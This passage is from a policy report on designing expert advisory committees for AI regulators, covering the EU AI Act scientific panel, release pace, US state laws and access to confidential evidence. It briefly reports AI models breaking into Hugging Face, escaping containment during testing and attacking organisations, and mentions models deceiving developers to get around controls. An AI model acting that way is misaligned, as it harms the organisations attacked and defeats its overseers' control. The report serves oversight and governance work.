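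The panel could also hold a hearing with outside stakeholders. Only three members need to ask before the chair may request that the secretariat organise one, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Hearings are a useful way to bring in experts whose ties to AI companies keep them off the panel, but a company with something to hide can decline to attend.

Because the rules limit who sees confidential documents, most of the 60 panel members may have to vote on an alert without reading the evidence. If only a rapporteur and two contributors have read the company's test results, and all three support an alert, it still needs votes from at least 28 of the other 57 members, who have only a summary to go on. Those members may be right to trust their colleagues, but their votes add little independent judgement about what the documents show.

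Giving 60 people in dozens of institutions full access would increase the risk of a leak, and some of these documents would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Short of that, the three readers could each write a separate assessment before comparing notes, so that other members could see whether the three had reached the same view independently. The AI Office could also let a few more members read the most important documents in a secure room before the panel votes on an alert.

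### What the Commission controls

Article 68 forbids members to take instructions from anyone, and nothing in the rules lets the Commission edit an opinion or stop the panel from voting on an alert. The Commission's influence comes from appointing the chair on the members' recommendation, choosing who drafts the panel's advice, supplying the secretariat that must agree to the rules of procedure, and paying only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members are therefore not paid for work on an alert they start themselves, even if it has a rapporteur.

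The regulation is slightly inconsistent about who appoints rapporteurs. Its preamble gives that power to the chair and the secretariat together. One article gives it to the Commission, in consultation with the chair, and another refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat. The secretariat consists of Commission staff, so it makes little difference whether the secretariat or the Commission officially decides. It would matter much more if the chair had to agree, because the members' preferred candidate would then have a veto over who drafts the panel's advice, but the binding articles require only consultation.

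Most of these arrangements are defensible individually. Somebody has to divide up the work, and the AI Office knows which decisions are coming. The Office is also small, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. If all 60 panel members could send that unit requests at any time, it might spend more time answering them than examining models.

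The arrangements look worse in combination, especially when the AI Office is part of the problem. If ten members thought it had been too slow to investigate a model, they would have to work on the case without pay. They might also have no rapporteur, in which case they could not ask for the company's documents. Even with a rapporteur, they would need the AI Office to judge the request necessary. If they persuaded 21 colleagues anyway, the AI Office would decide whether its own inaction had been a mistake. It could close the alert and would have no stated duty to explain why.

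The ACRS's elected chairman, daily pay and separate office protect it better against this, although the NRC's new rule would restrict its freedom to start general reviews. A designer could reasonably combine the EU panel's right to start work with the ACRS's pay and staffing.

### The first six months

The European Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. According to the Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. By November the Commission was using those titles, so it seems to have accepted their choice.

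The first serious test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In August the Commission used its new information powers for the first time. It demanded details from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. Nothing in that report suggests the panel was involved.

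On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, joined the panel's special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks.

After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. The panel's questions probably went into a second round of requests, since the Commission had already sent some requests by 9 October. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,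 described additional requests in late November that also covered reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

This is the best evidence so far that the panel has affected what the AI Office does. Monitoring was on the agenda on 9 October and then appeared in the requests, so panel members may have pushed for it. But the AI Office may have put monitoring on the agenda because it already planned to ask about it. The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. It could do so after the investigation by publishing its own draft next to the final version, with the panel's additions marked.

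Members may not see the answers to the questions they suggested. The regulation's right of access covers information that the Commission obtains after a rapporteur formally requests it with the support of 20 members, and the Commission does not mention any such request. The AI Office could still show the replies to members it appoints to advise on the case. This would be sensible, because people who helped write a technical question are often the best judges of whether a reply answers it.

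In mid-November the panel's leaders met the Advisory Forum, and on 18 November the chair briefed the member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office described its enforcement work and the priorities on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited members to propose their own topics. Members then discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and social risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

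The invitation to propose topics is encouraging. The AI Office will discuss the proposals with the panel, and how the Office responds to a proposal it finds inconvenient will be better evidence of how much control members have over the agenda. The panel is still deciding what to work on, almost six months into a two-year term.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any opinion, recommendation or qualified alert from the panel. The panel had probably issued no opinions, because the secretariat would normally have to publish them without undue delay. The lack of announcements is weaker evidence that there were no alerts, because the AI Office might have received one and kept it private. As of 5 November, the Commission's web page on the panel did not include any rules of procedure, although the panel has to adopt and publish them.

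The companies had disclosed the summer's attacks and the AI Office was already asking questions, so a formal alert from the panel would have given it little new information. The lack of a public alert therefore does not show that the panel was timid. An alert is most useful when the AI Office has missed a danger or would rather not act on it, and no such case is publicly known.

The United Nations published its scientific panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September. The announcement quoted Yoshua Bengio as the panel's co-chair; he also sits on the EU panel. The EU panel has published nothing on the subject, but it helped write questions that OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer. The UN panel cannot compel a company to answer questions.

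The EU panel may soon have a more demanding task. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

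Part of the dispute will be legal. The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether that exemption covers models that escape from a test. The panel cannot settle this legal point, but it could advise on whether the companies should have foreseen that their models might escape, and whether their risk assessments were reasonable for systems that capable. It would be a bad sign if the AI Office investigated without asking the panel either question, since few cases would suit these experts better.

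### Changes the Commission could make itself

The Commission wrote the panel's regulation as an implementing act, with the approval of a committee of member states. It can therefore amend the regulation without a vote in the European Parliament, and the preamble already mentions a possible review.

The most useful amendment would require the AI Office to send the panel written reasons whenever it closes an alert. The Office could publish the alert and the reasons six months later, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. It would still be free to disagree with the panel, and outsiders could eventually judge who had been right.

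A second amendment could help members who start an alert themselves. Once 20 panel members supported the work, the Commission would have to appoint a rapporteur and two contributors and pay them at the usual rate. The regulation already requires 20 members to support a request for company information, so the same threshold should be enough to screen out one member's private concern. The Commission could also limit the AI Office to one request for further information per alert, unless the panel agreed to more.

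Some improvements do not need an amendment. The AI Office can give reasons voluntarily, starting with the first alert it closes. The panel's rules of procedure could provide for a yearly public count of alerts sent, acted on and closed, without naming the models. The count would not reveal any company's secrets, and it would at least show whether the panel was using its most important power.

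## Adjusting the design to the speed, secrecy and law of frontier AI

Frontier AI companies release new models every few weeks, usually without the kind of application that starts a reactor or drug review. They keep much of the evidence about these models secret, and experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety. Each of these differences changes what an AI regulator's committee should do.

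### How fast models change

Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagship models between 1 January and 22 September 2026, or about one every 19 days. The count comes from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The table compares that pace with the lengths the NRC has published for three safety reviews.

| NRC safety review | Length | Flagship releases in the same time |
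|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 test reactor | 10 months | 16 |
| TerraPower's sodium-cooled Kemmerer 1 reactor | 18 months | 29 |
| NuScale's larger reactor design | 22 months | 35 |

The ACRS accounts for only a small part of these reviews, but even its letter on Hermes 2 took 1.4 months, more than twice the average gap between AI releases.

The 19-day average somewhat overstates the problem because it combines two companies and several product lines. Anthropic released successive versions of its Opus model on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, about two months apart. Some releases are also closely related to a model that reviewers could already have examined. The programmer Simon Willison thinks of the September version, Opus 5.5, as "cheap Fable", after a more expensive Anthropic model (Willison 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*). A committee could deal with such a model quickly,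 as the ACRS did with Hermes 2.

But releases also come in clusters. In the first week of September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models between Tuesday and Thursday, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Governments can move quickly too. Willison recounts that the US government placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release in June, which effectively banned it until 1 July. A committee that needed two weeks' notice would have met too late to advise on imposing the ban, though it could have advised on whether to lift it.

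But it could have prepared. In April, Anthropic had announced a related model, Claude Mythos, and said it was too dangerous to release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Members who examined Mythos then would have had about two months to think about what a restricted version should not be able to do. An AI committee therefore needs to see models before release, and sometimes models the company does not plan to release.

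### Three ways to keep up

**Standing subgroups** divide the committee by subject, for example into cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Their members follow one field all year and have their access arranged before a case arrives. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a large version for the UN, with an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups of the same size, or up to 100 experts in total. That is far more than most regulators could use. Three or four subgroups of four people would be more practical, but a danger that falls between two subjects might not clearly belong to either subgroup. The chair should be able to assign such a case to members from both.

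**Fast written opinions** suit incidents. The regulator sends three or four members a question and the documents, and each replies separately within, say, ten working days. Nobody has to arrange a meeting, and members cannot simply follow the first speaker. But they will seldom have time to obtain new evidence, so they depend on what the company and the regulator's staff have sent them. Each opinion should therefore list the evidence the member would have liked to see. In the US, the law setting up the committee should explicitly provide for these opinions, because the exemption from public-meeting rules does not cover a subgroup that advises the agency directly.

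**Reviews of a developer's methods** examine how a company tests its models, what result would make it delay a release, and who has the authority to stop one. A method usually outlasts several models, so advice about it stays useful for longer. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. These reviews also cover what happens inside a company before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a committee that reviewed only released products would have had no reason to examine the arrangements that failed.

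A company can apply a good method badly, or keep using it on a model for which it no longer works. The committee should therefore check each method against one or two actual models a year, and choose the models itself.

The committee should mainly review methods, using subgroups, and give fast opinions only in emergencies. Either way, it can save time by starting before the regulator's staff have finished. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months in the NRC's construction permit reviews to parallel reviews, better management and engagement with the ACRS.

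### What a committee could review under US state law

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and none of them requires a company to get a model approved before releasing it. New York and Illinois come closest. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This amounts to registration rather than a safety licence, because the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

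The laws still create documents that a committee could review. They apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The details below come from *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025); *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the final RAISE Act; and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Illinois law.

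| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Published safety framework | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, reviewed yearly | Yes, from 2028, reviewed yearly |
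| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

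**Safety frameworks** are the best starting point for a committee. A company must describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using models internally. If the company changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws do not set a level of safety, so a company can comply with a weak framework as long as it publishes and follows it. A committee could tell the regulator which frameworks are weak.

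When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and of how far outsiders were involved. A committee could use these summaries to choose which models to check against the framework.

**Incident reports** are of limited use because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably have qualified only as deception, and even that could be disputed. A committee that saw only reportable incidents might never have learned of it.

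In November 2026, the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group also called for learning from "failures and near misses" (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*). New York could partly do this without new legislation, because its office may make rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

**Internal risk summaries** cover models that a company uses itself. Large developers must normally send one to the state every three months. California restricts access to staff "with a specific need to know the information", and New York restricts it to authorised personnel. Outside advisers might not qualify, so a state should appoint committee members as part-time officials or amend the law to name the committee among those allowed access.

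Audits in Illinois will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work, and the auditor's report must explain any deviations. But a committee may not see the full report. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill, gives the auditor unredacted documents but lets the company redact the report before the state sees it. A legislature that wants expert advice on audits should give the committee the unredacted report.

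The states could also use a committee to keep their laws up to date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider the views of academics, industry and others, but no standing group exists to supply them. New York's office must report each year from 2028 and recommend any changes to the law.

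Under California's SB 53, a 14-member consortium, including four experts in technology and AI, would plan a public computing cluster if the state provides funding. It would dissolve after delivering its report. The legislature could as easily have used the same law to create a permanent group to read the safety frameworks.

Together, these documents provide the fixed point that compulsory referral needs. A state could require its regulator to send the committee:

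- each large developer's safety framework once a year, and any material change to it
- each report of a critical safety incident
- any audit that finds a material deviation from the law
- any proposal to change the legal definitions.

New York and Illinois might not need to fund a committee's work from general taxation. Large developers there must cover the costs of administering each state's law, and those could plausibly include the costs of a committee. The regulator should collect the money and pay the members, so that no company pays its own reviewers.

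### Proposals for a new regulator

Several groups have proposed regulators with more power than the three states have given theirs. ControlAI, a campaign group, suggests a licensing system for advanced AI in which a new Scientific Advisory Group would advise the regulator's board on capabilities, risks and safety measures. Licensing would give such a group a clear point at which to review each case, but at the present pace of releases the group would also need a way to skip minor ones. The AI Now Institute includes federal advisory committees in its discussion of how an FDA-style AI regulator might work.

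In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body. He modelled it on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms under government supervision and is funded by them (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The body would include a board of independent technical experts to review AI models (Claims Journal, 2026). According to a Lawfare article whose author had proposed a similar structure in April, Google adopted the idea in June and the White House was reviewing its own version in July.

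The experts on such a board would need protection from both the AI companies and the body's own staff. The companies would fund the body, so they should have no say in who sits on the board or in its budget for a particular review. The body would make or enforce standards, so its staff might not welcome experts who thought those standards were poor. Letting the board send its advice directly to the federal supervisor would help with both problems.

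*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a federal regulator set safety standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research. A standing committee would be an obvious way to bring in the independent research, because companies and government staff already have their own ways to contribute.

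### Clearances and access to models

Committee members cannot judge a company's methods from only what it publishes. They may need to sign a confidentiality agreement to see trade secrets, such as how the company trained its model. They may also need a security clearance, granted after a government background check, to see classified information, such as an intelligence agency's view of who might misuse the model.

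Civilian regulators have reviewed secret technology before. Although the details of naval reactors are classified, the NRC completed an independent safety review of the propulsion plant for the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines in 10 months, four months less than planned.

Security clearances can take months, so members should apply on appointment rather than waiting for the first secret case. Clearances also give the government a way to control who sits on the committee, because an official who cannot lawfully dismiss a critic might withdraw the critic's clearance instead. The law should require written reasons for withdrawing a clearance and allow an appeal to someone outside the regulator. Members without clearance should be able to keep doing all work that doesn't require it.

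Nationality can also limit advisers' access to models. Claims Journal reports that the export controls of June 2026 blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. If a similar rule applied to advisers, most members of the EU panel could lose access to a model in the middle of a review. A regulator outside the US should ask American companies and the US government for a standing exemption in advance.

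Members also need to use the models. The safest arrangement is a secure room with a logged connection to the model, where they can test it but not copy it. In return, companies are likely to ask for restrictions like those in the engrossed text of the Illinois audit provisions, which let a developer require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but a reviewer who cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend a criticism six months later. The regulator could keep the notes in its own secure store, where members could consult them but the company could not.

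Some tests require more computing power or preparation than a part-time adviser can manage. Members could design these tests and have a government laboratory run them.

### Advice that nobody can publish in full

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

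The secrecy is reasonable because a description of the method could let an attacker reproduce it before banks, hospitals and governments have replaced the vulnerable systems. But it leaves the public relying on the two companies and the government for several important claims. The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

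A committee with a few cleared cryptographers could check those claims and write two reports. The confidential one would contain the mathematics, the affected algorithms and an estimate of how long an attacker would need to find the same thing. The public one might be a single page covering:

- whether the members had seen the full findings and agreed that the weaknesses are real
- whether they agreed that there is no immediate threat, and how confident they were
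- whether the newer standards seem safe from the same method
- how soon organisations should switch
- whether any member disagreed with these answers.

Even this page could help an attacker. If members advised one industry to switch much sooner than the others, readers might guess which algorithm was weak. The regulator should therefore be able to ask members to remove a sentence on security grounds, but not to change a conclusion. California's rule for companies is a good model. A developer that redacts a document must describe what it has removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years.

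The public report should also include a date when the committee will reconsider keeping the method secret. Once most systems have switched to the new standards, the reasons for hiding it will be much weaker. Without a set date, officials have little incentive to reopen an old file, particularly if it shows that they acted slowly.

This case would probably not have reached a committee that saw only incident reports. Nobody was injured and the models did not deceive their developers, so the discovery does not fit the states' definition of a critical safety incident. To see discoveries like this, a committee would need either the power to receive them directly from companies or a regulator willing to refer them.

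### How to advise without an agreed standard

Drug advisers can ask whether there is substantial evidence that a drug works, and reactor advisers have numerical safety goals. No equivalent standard exists for AI models, so two experts can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is safe.

It helps to record separately what the tests found, what members think the results imply, and how much risk they consider acceptable. Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model give dangerous instructions and never succeed. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. The committee could therefore say that the success rate is probably below 1 per cent, provided that the attempts were independent and resembled real ones.

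Even a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 successful attacks a year if the model's many users made a million attempts. The regulator needs to know both the failure rate and the expected number of successes, and how far the committee's members trust the test. Real attackers may be more skilled than the testers, and repeating the test would not reveal this.

The implications are harder to put into numbers, but members can still give probabilities. Suppose four reviewers estimate the chance that a model would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, and answer 5, 10, 10 and 40 per cent. The mean is about 16 per cent and the median is 10. If the regulator planned to act at 15 per cent, the choice between mean and median would decide whether it acted. The committee should report all four figures and find out why one member's estimate is so much higher. She may have seen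 a test that the others missed, or she may define "substantially" differently.

If members still disagree after that conversation, the report should name the evidence that would settle the question. Two members might agree, for example, that a trial with 50 inexperienced volunteers would change their minds. The regulator then knows what evidence to ask for next, which is more useful than a compromise sentence that all four members can sign.

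Over time the committee can also check its own judgement. Members could forecast things that will soon be known, such as whether outside testers will defeat a new safeguard within three months. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the testers succeed, a member who gave 80 per cent scores 0.04 and one who gave 20 per cent scores 0.64. A record of small forecasts is better than none, although nobody can score forecasts of catastrophes this way, and someone who predicts small events well may be poor at judging large ones.

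The committee should decide how much certainty to require based on what could go wrong. The EU's scientific and ethics advisers recommend letting lower-risk uses develop faster, while requiring stronger tests and safeguards for systems that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. A committee could accept moderate confidence for a feature that the company can switch off in an hour. It could ask for much more before a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), because nobody can recall them.

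Under ARI's blueprint, standards would never fall below a level already set. This would stop a future government from quietly weakening them, but it could also lock in a poor test. A sensible compromise would fix the level of protection and let the committee recommend better ways of measuring it.

### How many members the work needs

The committee's workload determines how many members it needs. Suppose it does 10 reviews a year, six of developers' frameworks and four of incidents or audits. If four reviewers spend 15 days each on every review, the work takes 10 × 4 × 15 = 600 days a year. If each member can give 50 days a year, the committee needs 600 ÷ 50 = 12 members.

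The same assumptions show what it would take to review models individually.

| What the committee reviews | Reviews a year | Days | Members at 50 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, incidents and audits | 10 | 600 | 12 |
| Every flagship model from Anthropic and OpenAI | 19 | 1,140 | 23 |
| The same, plus flagships from ten Chinese companies | 58 | 3,480 | 70 |

The last two rows use the pace of releases up to September 2026, when 新智元 counted at least 28 Chinese flagships. Both rows leave out Google and Meta, so the true figures would be higher.

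Twelve members is a minimum, because the calculation leaves out the time members need to read each other's reviews. If every member spends one day on each review that they did not work on, a committee of 14 has just enough time (600 days of reviewing and 100 of reading). If the committee also keeps a fifth of its time for work it chooses itself, it needs 19 members. Recusals will raise the number further, particularly if only two members know about biological weapons and one of them has a grant from the company under review.

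Fifty days a year is about one day a week. At that rate, a 15-day review would take 15 weeks, during which Anthropic and OpenAI might release five more flagship models. Members should instead agree to clear most of their diaries for three weeks, two or three times a year. For emergencies, a few members could be on call each month, with the time counted towards their 50 days.

The 15-day figure is a guess, so a new committee should record how long its reviews take. Bowen and colleagues recommend that the ACRS publish estimates of what its reviews will cost applicants and that the NRC disclose how much staff time those reviews take. An AI regulator could do both from the first year, so that critics and supporters don't have to argue from averages.

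### Whether testing institutes and auditors make a committee unnecessary

Britain's AI Security Institute and similar government bodies already test models full-time, and auditors in Illinois will soon read companies' unredacted documents every year. This raises the question of what a dozen part-time advisers could add. They could also delay decisions, add expense and increase the risk of leaks.

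Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to delay any model that scores above 50 per cent on a test of biological knowledge. A government institute tests the new model, which scores 40 per cent. An auditor confirms that the company ran its own test properly and had the staff and authority to stop the release. Both have done their jobs well, but neither has necessarily considered the committee's questions: whether 50 per cent is a sensible limit, and whether a test of knowledge reveals much about a person's ability to make a weapon.

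An institute could also take them on, and its researchers may know more about the subject than any adviser. But those researchers may have designed the test, and they work for the same government as the regulator. If ministers want a model released quickly, outsiders with secure terms can object more easily than staff whose budget depends on those ministers. An auditor's weakness is that the company chooses it and can hire another one next year, even though the Illinois provisions forbid the company to make payment depend on the result.

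The objection is right that testing should come first, though. Without reliable test results, a committee would mostly be exchanging opinions, and one that works 50 days a year cannot build a laboratory. The EU's scientific and ethics advisers want Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. That will take permanent staff and computing power. A small country that can afford only one body should start with a testing institute, or share one with its neighbours, and ask a few outside experts to review its methods each year.

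A regulator that has an advisory committee, a testing institute and auditors should keep their work separate. The committee should leave routine tests to the institute and compliance checks to the auditors, and spend its time on whether the tests and the company's limits are good enough. It should be able to ask the institute for one more experiment, or ask an auditor to explain a finding. If it repeats their work, it has probably taken on too many routine cases.
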